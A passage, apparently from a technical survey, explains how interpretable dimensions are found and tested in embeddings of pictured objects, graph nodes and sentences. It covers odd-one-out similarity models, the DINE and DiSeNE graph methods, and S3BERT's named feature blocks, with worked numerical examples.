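Liu and Han also found that the components with the heaviest tails tended to respond to a single token or a short phrase, while those that depended on more context had lighter tails. ICA's criterion therefore affects what kind of feature it finds. It readily finds topics that apply strongly to a few words, such as chemistry or boxing. A property that varies gradually across the vocabulary, such as formality, may roughly follow a bell curve. The criterion would then not favor giving that property an axis, even if it contributed to the similarity of every pair.

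## Pictured objects: dimensions learned from odd-one-out choices

ICA finds axes for an existing embedding. Psychologists have instead built a preference for certain axes into the fitting itself, using people's judgments of pictured objects. In their embeddings, no coordinates are negative, many are close to zero, and most dimensions are easy to name. Researchers have since fitted the same kind of embedding to the choices of an image classifier and two chatbots, to compare what similarity depends on in people and in models.

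### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car the most similar pair.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that odd-one-out choices, unlike rating scales, don't require different people to interpret a scale in the same way.

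The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, suggest that given a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, people might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

A set of 1,854 objects contains 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, sampled about 0.14% of them. The sample consisted of 1.46 million choices by around 5,000 people (Riesenhuber, 2020, *How the mind sees the world*).

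They fitted the embedding with a method that Zheng and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Each object has a vector x, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors. The probability that people judge i and j to be the closest pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(i, j) = exp(x_i·x_j) / (exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k))

This is the same softmax as in CLIP's loss, applied to three pairs. Fitting adjusts the coordinates to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Coordinates cannot be negative, and a penalty proportional to their sum pushes many of them toward zero. The embedding started with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained after the researchers discarded those with only tiny values.

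In the 2019 version, which used nearly the same amount of data, the embedding correctly predicted 63.7% of new choices. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no model could exceed about 67.3% because people disagree. Zheng and colleagues also collected choices for every possible triplet of 48 objects. The similarities predicted by the embedding correlated at 0.90 with those measured from these choices.

### How the constraints limit rotation

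The softmax depends only on dot products, so without constraints any rotation of the embedding would predict the choices equally well. Requiring nonnegative coordinates rules out many rotations. For example, if two objects have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), rotating them 45 degrees counterclockwise gives (1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the constraint forbids the second because it has a negative coordinate.

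If every dimension has at least one object that is zero on all the other dimensions, the only rotations that keep all coordinates nonnegative are those that reorder the dimensions. Each of these objects lies along an axis, so the rotation must send every axis to a direction with no negative coordinates. Rotation also keeps these directions perpendicular, and two nonnegative vectors are perpendicular only if they are never both positive on the same dimension. Each new direction must therefore lie along a single axis.

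Real embeddings don't quite meet this condition. In the 2019 embedding, the simplest object had three nonzero coordinates and the median object had 14. Some rotation may therefore be possible without producing negative values, and the penalty then determines which of the permitted axes the embedding uses. A vector of length one adds 1 to the sum of coordinates if it lies along an axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between two axes, so the penalty favors axes that pass close to many objects.

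The scale of a dimension isn't arbitrary either, unlike in some recommender embeddings. Each object has only one vector, so stretching a dimension changes the predicted choices.

No coordinate is negative, so each dimension's contribution to a dot product is zero or positive. Contributions therefore can't cancel, and each dimension's share of the dot product lies between 0 and 100%. Two objects can have nothing in common on a dimension, but they can't have opposite signs on it.

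The penalty can also reduce the number of dimensions. If two dimensions have the same values for every object, the fit can merge them. An object with a coordinate of 1 on both adds 2 to the sum, whereas a single coordinate of 1.41 gives the same dot products and adds only 1.41. Zheng and colleagues use this argument to explain why the method discards surplus dimensions automatically. The fit can also merge two properties that are merely similar, if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slight loss of accuracy.

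### A dimension's relevance to one choice

For the three objects above, the dot products are 2 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and 1 for the second and third. The softmax gives these probabilities of being judged the closest pair:

| Dimensions kept | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Second only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
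| First only | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Deleting the first dimension lowers the probability of the first pair from 0.67 to 0.21. This drop of about 0.45 is the dimension's relevance to the choice. Deleting only the second dimension raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.79, so its relevance is −0.12. A dimension can have negative relevance even though all its contributions are positive, because it may add more to a competing pair.

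Vector length matters here, unlike in cosine similarity. The first and second objects have the same cosine as the second and third, 0.71, yet the first pair is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Doubling the first object's vector to (4, 0) would leave every cosine unchanged and raise the first pair's probability to 0.94. Zheng and colleagues did not fix the lengths, so the model could represent nearly certain choices. With nonnegative vectors of length one, the dot products would lie between 0 and 1, and no pair's probability could exceed 0.58. CLIP avoids this limit by dividing its cosines by a small temperature.

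As with the constant dimensions in language models, a dimension can contribute a lot to similarity without being relevant. If all three objects also had a coordinate of 3 on another dimension, it would supply 9 of the first pair's 11 points of similarity, but deleting it would not change the predictions. Fitting would tend to remove such a dimension, because it adds to the penalty without improving the predictions.

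Deleting one dimension at a time can also miss dimensions that duplicate each other. Suppose two objects both have the vector (2, 2) and the third is (0, 0). The matching pair has a probability of 0.999, and deleting either dimension only lowers it to 0.965. Each dimension therefore has a relevance of 0.03, although deleting both would reduce the probability to one in three.

The logarithm of the odds between two pairs avoids this problem, because it is an exact sum over dimensions. For objects a, b and c,

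log( P(a, b) / P(b, c) ) = b_1 (a_1 − c_1) + … + b_d (a_d − c_d)

In the original example, the first dimension adds 2 and the second subtracts 1. The total is 1, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1.

### An image classifier on the same task

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the task to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the activations in the network's second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million random triplets, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

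They then fitted one embedding to these simulated choices and another to 4.7 million human choices, using VICE, a Bayesian method that also favors sparse, nonnegative coordinates. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. The similar totals are little evidence that the embeddings are alike, since the two datasets differ in size and the dimensions were quite different.

Twelve people named the network's dimensions by looking at 30 images for each one, including some with only moderately high values, and suggesting up to five labels. The labels for the human dimensions came from the earlier work. Two other raters classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. For example, "round" and "green" are visual, while "food-related" is semantic.

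Most human dimensions were semantic, whereas visual and mixed dimensions had a much larger role in VGG-16. Four other networks also had a visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP. Telling people to focus on the object probably did not cause this difference between people and networks, because asking them to consider the whole image did not detectably change their choices in a separate experiment with 300 triplets.

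Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the raters' distinction between visual and semantic dimensions was arbitrary. They predicted each dimension's values from text-only embeddings of the objects' names. Semantic dimensions should be easier to predict this way, and they were. The predictions separated semantic from visual dimensions with up to 90% balanced accuracy for the human embedding. This supports the raters' classification more than the contrast between people and networks. The test left out mixed and unclear dimensions, and by this measure the semantic bias was very similar in people and networks.

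### Checking the names against images

If a dimension encodes roundness, changing an object's shape should change its value on that dimension. Testing such predictions requires calculating the dimensions for new images, so Mahner and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the network's activations to each dimension. Each regression explained at least 75% of the variance.

The researchers then checked the labels in three ways. Heatmaps showed which parts of an image most affected a dimension, and these parts generally fitted its label. Pictures generated to maximize a chosen dimension also fitted its label. Finally, the researchers edited single properties, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved, and the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected. The edits are the most direct evidence because they change one property and leave most of the image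 alone, but they cover only a few examples.

A comparison with the human dimensions revealed problems that these checks had missed. Animals consistently had high values on the human "animal" dimension, but the closest VGG-16 dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for some cages, mesh and natural objects. A dimension that seemed to encode string also responded to objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. A label can therefore fit the images with the highest values on a dimension but not fit many of the others.

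The best-matched pair of human and network dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily for the other pairs. The human and network pairwise similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55. Representational similarity analysis gives this overall figure but doesn't show which dimensions account for it.

### The same choice for different reasons

People and a network can pick the same odd one out because of different dimensions. Suppose each embedding has a food dimension and a redness dimension, in that order. A strawberry and a cherry are both (2, 1) in the human embedding and both (1, 2) in the network's. A tire is (0, 0) in each. In both embeddings, the probability of choosing the tire as the odd one out is 0.99. Deleting the food dimension lowers it to 0.58 for people but only to 0.96 for the network. Deleting redness instead lowers it to 0.96 for people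 and 0.58 for the network.

Mahner and colleagues deleted one dimension at a time for 10 million triplets and recorded which deletion affected the choice most. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on very different dimensions. The most relevant dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for the network. This difference was larger than the number of dimensions of each type would suggest, because semantic dimensions had a disproportionate effect on human choices.

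So agreement on choices is weak evidence that two systems represent objects alike. The better test is a triplet in which the important dimensions favor different pairs, such as a red food, a red object that isn't food, and a food that isn't red.

### ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to two chatbots, both now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each chose the odd one out in the 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. The researchers fitted a separate embedding to each chatbot's choices with Hebart and colleagues' method, then compared both embeddings with a 66-dimensional one derived from human choices.

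| Measure | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the same system's new choices | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Estimated best possible accuracy | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Correlation of predicted and measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Dimensions per object needed for 95–99% of performance | 7–13 | 3–8 | 2–10 |

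All three embeddings have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues kept that number to match the human one, though accuracy had stopped improving at about 60. They estimated the best possible accuracy by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each. The estimate for ChatGPT-3.5 is surprisingly low, given that they used a setting that makes answers nearly deterministic. If the true limit is higher, the embedding explains less of the model's behavior than the table suggests.

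All three embeddings had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The chatbots also had narrower ones, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people had broader categories. The human embedding had separate dimensions for red, white and black. ChatGPT-3.5 may have lacked these because the definitions it was given often don't mention color. But Gemini, which saw the photographs, had no dimensions for specific colors either.

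Deleting dimensions one at a time again helped explain particular disagreements. In one triplet, people's choice depended most on the "red" dimension, while ChatGPT-3.5's depended most on one the researchers called "protective".

These embeddings describe a model's answers, which may not match the cosine similarities of its internal embeddings. Du and colleagues compared the two in models whose internals they could access. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, similarities based on its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for cosines. The two correlated with each other at only 0.38. But the cosines came from the part of the model that processes images, so they leave out whatever its language part adds. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations with human similarities were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

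### Stability across fits

Fitting starts from random coordinates, so repeated runs give somewhat different dimensions. Zheng and colleagues ran their method 11 more times on the same data and got 47 to 50 dimensions each time. On average, about 39 dimensions from one run had a counterpart in another run with a correlation of at least 0.8.

Du and colleagues repeated their fits 20 times and scored each dimension's reproducibility by averaging its correlation with its best match in every run. For ChatGPT-3.5, 37 of the 66 dimensions scored above 0.90 and none scored below 0.51. Gemini's dimensions were less stable, with 31 scoring above 0.80 and one scoring only 0.22. Any interpretation of a single dimension should include that dimension's reproducibility score, because an average across dimensions does not show which ones are weak.

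Choosing the best match inflates these scores slightly, because some matches will be due to chance. Mahner and colleagues avoided this by finding each match on half of the objects and measuring the correlation on the other half. They ran 32 fits and kept the most reproducible one.

The number of dimensions can vary greatly with the method, so it is not a count of the properties that people use. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) converts the 4.7 million human choices into a table of pairwise similarities and factorizes it. Its 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of new choices, while the 66-dimensional embedding predicted 64.12%.

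Some evidence of stability comes only from comparing similarities, which can agree even when the dimensions differ, because rotating the axes doesn't change them. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, Filip, Lukavský and colleagues (2024) fitted embeddings to judgments of 30 wood samples. Their five best fits had between five and nine dimensions, and the similarities from the best fit had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from the other four. They conclude that the dimensions kept their meaning, but matching the dimensions directly, as the other studies did, is the better test.

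### Naming dimensions after seeing them

A reproducible dimension can still have the wrong name. People choose the name after looking at the objects with the highest values, and they may find a theme in almost any collection. This objection applies especially to the labels in Du and colleagues' study, because ten of the authors suggested them and the lead authors picked the final ones. As a partial control, Du and colleagues fitted dimensions to random representations and found that none of those dimensions were interpretable.

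How much agreement between raters helps depends on what they agree about. Mahner and colleagues' two raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a dimension was visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, and 90% of the time on whether it reflected one concept, several or none. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and two people can agree that a dimension is semantic while giving it different names. Both raters also worked in the researchers' laboratory.

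Hebart and colleagues tested whether people could understand the dimensions without having to name them. According to Riesenhuber, they showed people example images with high and low values on a dimension and asked them to rate other objects along it. These ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects. The participants must therefore have recognized a pattern in the examples and extended it to new objects.

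Other tests use descriptions that people wrote without seeing the dimensions. Zheng and colleagues predicted each of their 49 dimensions from a database of object properties that volunteers had listed, such as "is red" or "made of metal". The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.58. The listed properties account for about a third of the variation in a typical dimension, which supports many of the dimensions' names but leaves much unexplained.

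Filip and colleagues chose ten attributes in advance, including roughness and glossiness, and asked 45 people to rate the wood samples on them. The arrangement of the samples based on these ratings shared about half its variance with the arrangement based on similarity judgments.

Brain recordings provide another check. Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2025), in *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain*, analyzed existing magnetic recordings from the brains of four people, who had looked at more than 26,000 images while doing an unrelated task. A linear model could predict all 66 human dimensions from the recordings. This result alone doesn't favor the chosen axes, because a linear model that predicts two dimensions can usually predict mixtures of them too. The timing is more informative, because dimensions named for visual properties, such as "white" and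 "colorful", tended to peak about 125 milliseconds after an image appeared, while more conceptual ones, such as "food-related" and "transportation-related", rose slowly to a peak around 300 milliseconds.

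## Graph embeddings: dimensions checked against known communities

The names people give to the dimensions of a word or image embedding are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which dimensions it should have. Graphs, which are sets of nodes (such as people or web pages) with edges joining some pairs, allow a firmer test. Researchers can build a graph from communities they choose, embed its nodes, and see whether each dimension corresponds to one community. Such checks matter because the few studies that interpret node embeddings lack validation, as Lin, Neville and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Node Representation Interpretation through Relation Coherence*.

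The dot product of two nodes' embeddings predicts whether an edge joins them. DeepWalk, a widely used method, takes random walks through the graph and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often occur close together on a walk. Because the dot product is a sum over dimensions, we can attribute each edge to the dimensions that contribute most to the sum.

### Crediting an edge to dimensions

Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, measure how much dimension d helps to predict the edge between nodes u and v. They take the average product over all D dimensions and subtract the average without dimension d:

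μ_d = (sum of all products) / D − (sum of all products except u_d v_d) / (D − 1)

They call this the dimension's marginal utility for the edge. If m is the average of all D products, the formula simplifies to

μ_d = (u_d v_d − m) / (D − 1)

A dimension's utility for an edge is positive exactly when its product is above the average across dimensions for that edge. With products of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2, so only the first dimension has a positive utility. The utilities for an edge always sum to zero, so they compare dimensions with one another but don't show whether the embedding predicts the edge.

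A dimension's subgraph consists of the edges for which the dimension's utility is positive. Piaggesi and colleagues compare this subgraph with every community. Precision is the share of the subgraph's edges that belong to the community, and recall is the share of the community's edges that are in the subgraph. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the dimension's community match is its highest F1 score with any community.

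A second score measures sparsity, or how few edges a dimension's subgraph contains, with lower scores for smaller subgraphs. It is defined through entropy, but because every edge in a subgraph counts equally, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of edges in the subgraph divided by the logarithm of the number in the whole graph.

### Four linked cliques

A clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. Suppose a graph has four cliques, A to D, with four nodes each, joined in a ring by four extra edges that share no nodes. The graph has 24 edges inside cliques and 28 in total. If every node in A has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0), every node in B has (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on, the dot product is 1 for two nodes in the same clique and 0 for two nodes in different cliques. The embedding therefore predicts every edge except the four between cliques.

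Now rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, and the last two as well. The nodes in A become (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), those in B (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), those in C (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) and those in D (0, 0, −0.71, 0.71). Every dot product stays the same, but the subgraphs change:

| Axes | Dimensions | Edges in each subgraph | Precision | Recall | Community match | Sparsity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
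| One clique each | 1 to 4 | 6, all in one clique | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mixed in pairs | 1 and 3 | 12, in two cliques | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mixed in pairs | 2 and 4 | 13, in two cliques and the link between them | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The utility has a weakness when all four cliques are mixed evenly over all four dimensions. Each dimension's product for an edge inside a clique is then 0.25, so the edge's utilities are all zero. The subgraphs contain only the links between cliques, which are the edges the embedding fails to predict.

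Training DeepWalk on dot products doesn't favor dimensions that each match a single community. Piaggesi and colleagues trained it with eight dimensions on a graph of 80 nodes in eight cliques, and most of the dimensions didn't match any single clique.

### How DINE retrains an embedding

DINE converts an existing embedding into one whose dimensions have more distinct subgraphs. It uses an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate layer. The input is a node's DeepWalk vector, and the intermediate layer's values, each between 0 and 1, become the node's new embedding.

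Besides the reconstruction error, training minimizes two penalties. The first discourages overlap between dimensions. It is zero only if the vectors formed by each dimension's values over all nodes are perpendicular and of equal length in a suitable scaling. Because the values cannot be negative, this penalty favors giving each node a nonzero value in only one dimension. The second penalty discourages empty dimensions and is lowest when all dimensions have the same total weight.

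Neither penalty uses community labels. The original axes of the DeepWalk vectors don't matter much, because the autoencoder's first step is a linear map that can undo any rotation.

On the graph of eight cliques, the retrained dimensions matched individual cliques. Piaggesi and colleagues then tested link prediction on real networks. They hid 10% of the edges and measured the AUC, the probability that a hidden edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair.

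| Graph | Communities | Match, DeepWalk | Match, DINE | AUC, DeepWalk | AUC, DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (citations) | 35 | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed (citations) | 38 | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| Blog (social) | 10 | 0.432 | 0.590 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Flickr (social) | 9 | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
| Wiki (web pages) | 17 | 0.445 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

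The subgraphs also became smaller. On CiteSeer, the average sparsity score fell from 0.778 to 0.630, which means a typical subgraph shrank from about 16% of the edges to about 5%. SPINE, an earlier method that makes embeddings sparse, matched communities slightly better than DINE on three of the five graphs but had a lower AUC on all five.

These averages leave out the worst dimensions, because Piaggesi and colleagues ranked the dimensions by score and kept only enough to cover 90% of the edges. The community scores also lack a baseline. A dimension credited with every edge has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the largest community's share of the edges. If that share were 30%, which is possible in a graph with nine or ten communities, the match would be 0.46, about as high as DeepWalk's scores on Blog and Flickr.

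### What link prediction can miss

The AUC is a lenient test of how much information survives retraining, because most random pairs of nodes belong to different communities. Suppose 90% of linked pairs share a community, but only 4% of unlinked pairs do. An embedding that recorded only each node's community would still have an AUC of 0.93.

DINE greatly reduced performance on a more demanding task, image retrieval. Almeida, Kawai and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification*, linked images with similar features, embedded the resulting graphs, and used each image to search for others of the same class. Applying DINE to DeepWalk lowered the mean average precision of these searches from 87.1% to 45.5% on a set of flower photographs, and from 47.7% to 14.8% on a set of 200 bird species. They think this happened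 because DINE's sparse decomposition destroys fine detail. The test covers one type of graph and one set of image features, but it contradicts the view that DINE makes embeddings interpretable with little loss of performance.

Almeida and colleagues choose representative images from the collection and define each dimension as an image's similarity to one of them, so no one has to name the dimensions afterwards. A viewer still has to judge which feature of the representative image makes another image similar to it. The best version reached 97.6% on the flowers.

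### DiSeNE and 32 planted cliques

*Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) describes DINE's successor, DiSeNE, which learns separate dimensions from the start instead of retraining a finished embedding. DINE credits dimensions with an edge by comparing them with one another on that edge. DiSeNE instead takes a dimension's product for the edge and subtracts that dimension's average product over all edges. If a dimension adds the same large amount to every edge, like the constant dimensions in some language models, DINE would therefore credit it with every edge and DiSeNE with none.

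The researchers tested both methods on graphs with 32 planted cliques of ten nodes each. Two kinds of graph consist entirely of these cliques, with a few links between them. In two other kinds, the cliques are attached to a random network, and half of the nodes belong to no clique. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, either to predict missing edges or to recognize clique members. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dimensions that drove each correct answer matched the relevant clique.

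| Graph | Classifier predicts | DeepWalk | DeepWalk with DINE | DiSeNE (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | edges | 0.234 | 0.943 | 0.973 |
| Groups with random links | edges | 0.189 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Cliques on a network with hubs | edges | 0.173 | 0.744 | 0.943 |
| Cliques on a uniform random network | edges | 0.153 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Cliques on a network with hubs | clique members | 0.146 | 0.320 | 0.820 |
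| Cliques on a uniform random network | clique members | 0.141 | 0.325 | 0.797 |

These results are good evidence that both methods can recover separate communities when a graph has them. DINE nearly matches DiSeNE when every node belongs to a clique, but scores far lower when half the nodes don't and the task is to recognize clique members. Each score is the best over seven embedding sizes, and someone with an unlabeled graph couldn't choose the size this way.

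On real graphs, DiSeNE's lead was less consistent. Its average community match on the citation network Cora was 0.834, compared with 0.511 for DeepWalk with DINE. On a network of interacting proteins, DINE scored 0.569 and DiSeNE 0.515.

### Degree and clustering instead of communities

A dimension may reflect a node's role in the graph, such as hub or bridge, rather than its community. In *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024) therefore relate dimensions to features such as degree (a node's number of edges) and clustering coefficient (the share of its neighbor pairs that are linked). For each node, they multiply every embedding coordinate by every feature value and arrange the results in a table with a row per dimension and a column per feature. Their method, XM, adds penalties to an embedding's training so that these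 tables have fewer large entries and different rows emphasize different features.

These features can't identify a community in the ring of four cliques, because every clique has two nodes with degree 3 and clustering coefficient 1, and two linking nodes with degree 4 and clustering coefficient 0.5. Shafi and colleagues show the same limitation with two linked cliques, then distinguish the cliques by adding positional features such as the distance to a chosen node. They stress that the user has to pick features that suit the question.

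With XM, the AUC for link prediction stayed within 2% of the original methods' AUC on average. The evidence that the explanations improved is weaker, because an entry in a node's table is large whenever the coordinate and the feature are both large for that node, even if they are unrelated across the graph. For example, a dimension with the same high value at every node would seem to encode degree at every hub. Correlating each dimension with each feature across all nodes would be a better test.

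Shafi and colleagues score the tables by their nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In one email network the norm fell from about 8 to 1.6, and they conclude that two simple patterns can now approximate a table that used to need eight. But a table made by multiplying two lists has only one such pattern, and rescaling its entries to run from 0 to 1 adds at most one more. The lower norm shows that the entries became smaller or fewer, not that the table became simpler in this sense.

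### When the communities are unknown or overlap

The Louvain method, an algorithm that divides a graph into densely linked groups, supplied the reference communities for the real networks in DINE's results table. Louvain finds these groups from the graph's edges, and the embedding is derived from the same edges. A high match therefore means that two summaries of the same edges agree, but it doesn't establish that the groups correspond to anything outside the graph, such as research fields or friendships. Louvain also returns a division for any graph, so a useful control would be to shuffle the edges while keeping each node's degree, then repeat the whole analysis.

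Overlapping communities complicate both scoring and training. Suppose two cliques of four nodes share one node, S. An ideal embedding gives the other members of the first clique (1, 0), those of the second (0, 1), and S itself (1, 1). Each dimension's subgraph is then exactly one clique. But Louvain assigns each node to only one community. If S is assigned to the first, its three edges to the second clique count as edges between communities. The second dimension then has a precision of only 0.5 and a match of 0.67, even though it identifies the second clique exactly.

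DINE's overlap penalty would also push S toward one clique. If S became (1, 0), its dot product with the other members of the second clique would fall to zero, and the embedding would miss three real edges. The reconstruction error may prevent this, but we can't tell how often from planted cliques that never overlap. A newer method, GraphHull, has a similar restriction. According to *Archetypal Graph Generative Models* (2026), it builds interpretable communities into the embedding, using a geometry that keeps them disjoint.

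Social networks are a hard case because people belong to families, workplaces and schools at once. In *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure* (2025), Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues applied DINE to a network of all 17.4 million residents of the Netherlands, built from records of who shared a household, family, neighborhood, employer or school. They then used the embedding to predict which members of a survey panel had voted for a right-wing populist party. DINE concentrated much of the embedding's predictive value in dimension 17, but it didn't make the predictions more accurate.

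The network had no planted communities, so they interpreted the dimension using official records. Its marginal utility tended to be positive for ties between university classmates, negative for ties between vocational classmates, and near zero for most other ties. They concluded that it captured educational divides. The second-best embedding gave a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run. The "educational divides" label is less certain, because the utilities were also higher in richer, more urban municipalities, and "city life" might fit too.

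## Sentence embeddings: similarity split into named features

People assign a label such as "educational divides" by looking at a finished dimension and guessing what it encodes. For sentence embeddings, researchers have also listed the features first and then trained the model to put each one in a known part of the embedding, as in S3BERT. With sparse autoencoders, people still name the features afterwards, but the search covers many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Both approaches split a similarity score among features of meaning, whereas some other methods attribute it to words in the input.

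### Blocks with assigned meanings

In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) started with a 384-dimensional version of SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder. They reserved a block of 16 dimensions for each of 15 features and left the other 144 dimensions as a residual for everything else.

The features come from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The graph for "The man doesn't like cheese" links a liking event to the man, the cheese and a negation marker. A program can compare two graphs as wholes or in one respect, such as concepts, quantifiers or semantic roles (who does what to whom). Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1. If neither sentence contains a negation, the negation score is 1.

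The first training objective makes each block reproduce its own score. If F_k and F′_k are the two sentences' blocks for feature k, and M_k is the score from the graphs, training reduces the average over the 15 features of

(M_k − β_k cos(F_k, F′_k))²

where β_k is a learned number that adjusts the scale. The second objective keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original SBERT, which stays frozen during training:

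(cos_original − cos_new)²

The second objective restricts only the total similarity, so the model can move information between dimensions as long as that total stays the same. The residual can hold information that none of the 15 scores cover.

Parsing 1.5 million sentence pairs into graphs took about three weeks, but S3BERT needs no graphs after training. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither training objective, so the meaning belongs to the block as a whole rather than to any of its 16 dimensions. Opitz and colleagues note that only the similarity between two sentences' blocks can be interpreted directly, so a block means little for a single sentence.

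### "The man likes cheese"

SBERT gives "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" a cosine similarity of 0.80, and S3BERT gives them 0.77. S3BERT's blocks show where the sentences agree and differ, with a similarity of 0.90 for concepts and −0.30 for negation. Opitz and Frank conclude that the concepts raise the score and the negation lowers it.

How much the negation lowers the score depends on the lengths of the blocks. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the 15 block cosines and the residual's cosine, and the weight of block k is

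w_k = |F_k| |F′_k| / (|e| |e′|)

where e and e′ are the full embeddings. Opitz and Frank report the block cosines but not these weights. If every block's share of the squared length matched its share of the dimensions, each 16-dimensional block would have a weight of 0.042. The concepts would then contribute 0.04 and the negation −0.01. Even if the two sentences agreed completely on negation, the score would rise by only 0.05.

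The negation block therefore shows a difference that has little effect on the overall score. The block doesn't correct that score, and the second objective discourages correction by keeping the total near SBERT's 0.80.

Ranking the STS-B pairs by the residual alone, the unnamed part of the embedding, would give almost the same order as ranking them by S3BERT's overall similarity. The residual's similarity has a rank correlation of 0.993 with the overall similarity, compared with 0.883 for concepts and 0.619 for negation.

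### How well the blocks match their targets

Opitz and Frank tested the blocks on 2,500 new pairs of related sentences. The table shows the rank correlation between the graph scores and each of three kinds of cosine. The middle column uses the best assignment of SBERT's existing dimensions to features, without retraining.

| Feature | Full SBERT embedding | Selected SBERT dimensions | S3BERT block |
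|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic roles | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Coreference | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Named entities | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Quantifiers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

SBERT's stored dimensions reveal almost nothing about named entities, quantifiers or negation, even when an algorithm picks the best dimensions for each. Training makes a large difference for all three.

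The low figure for negation may be partly due to the test. If only 5% of the pairs differed in negation and the rest all scored 1, even a block that separated the two groups perfectly would have a rank correlation of just 0.38, because so many scores would be tied. Dropping the second objective raised the correlation only from 0.33 to 0.35, and giving the model the graphs raised it only to 0.36. A test with equal numbers of matching and differing pairs would show more clearly how well the block detects negation.

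Splitting the embedding into named blocks did not reduce accuracy. On the STS-B dataset, S3BERT's correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.837, compared with 0.831 for SBERT. On the SICK dataset, it was 0.791, compared with 0.789. Without the second objective, S3BERT's correlations fell to 0.517 on STS-B and 0.581 on SICK. The 15 features therefore can't replace the original embedding, and S3BERT is accurate largely because it keeps information they don't capture.

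### A few active features from a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ m + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n

Here m is a fixed vector, each d_i is the direction of one feature, and a_i is that feature's activation. The dictionary has many more features than the embedding has dimensions, but only a few activations are nonzero for any one text. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the sum as close to x as possible. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to apply the method to text embeddings, using 420,000 scientific abstracts.

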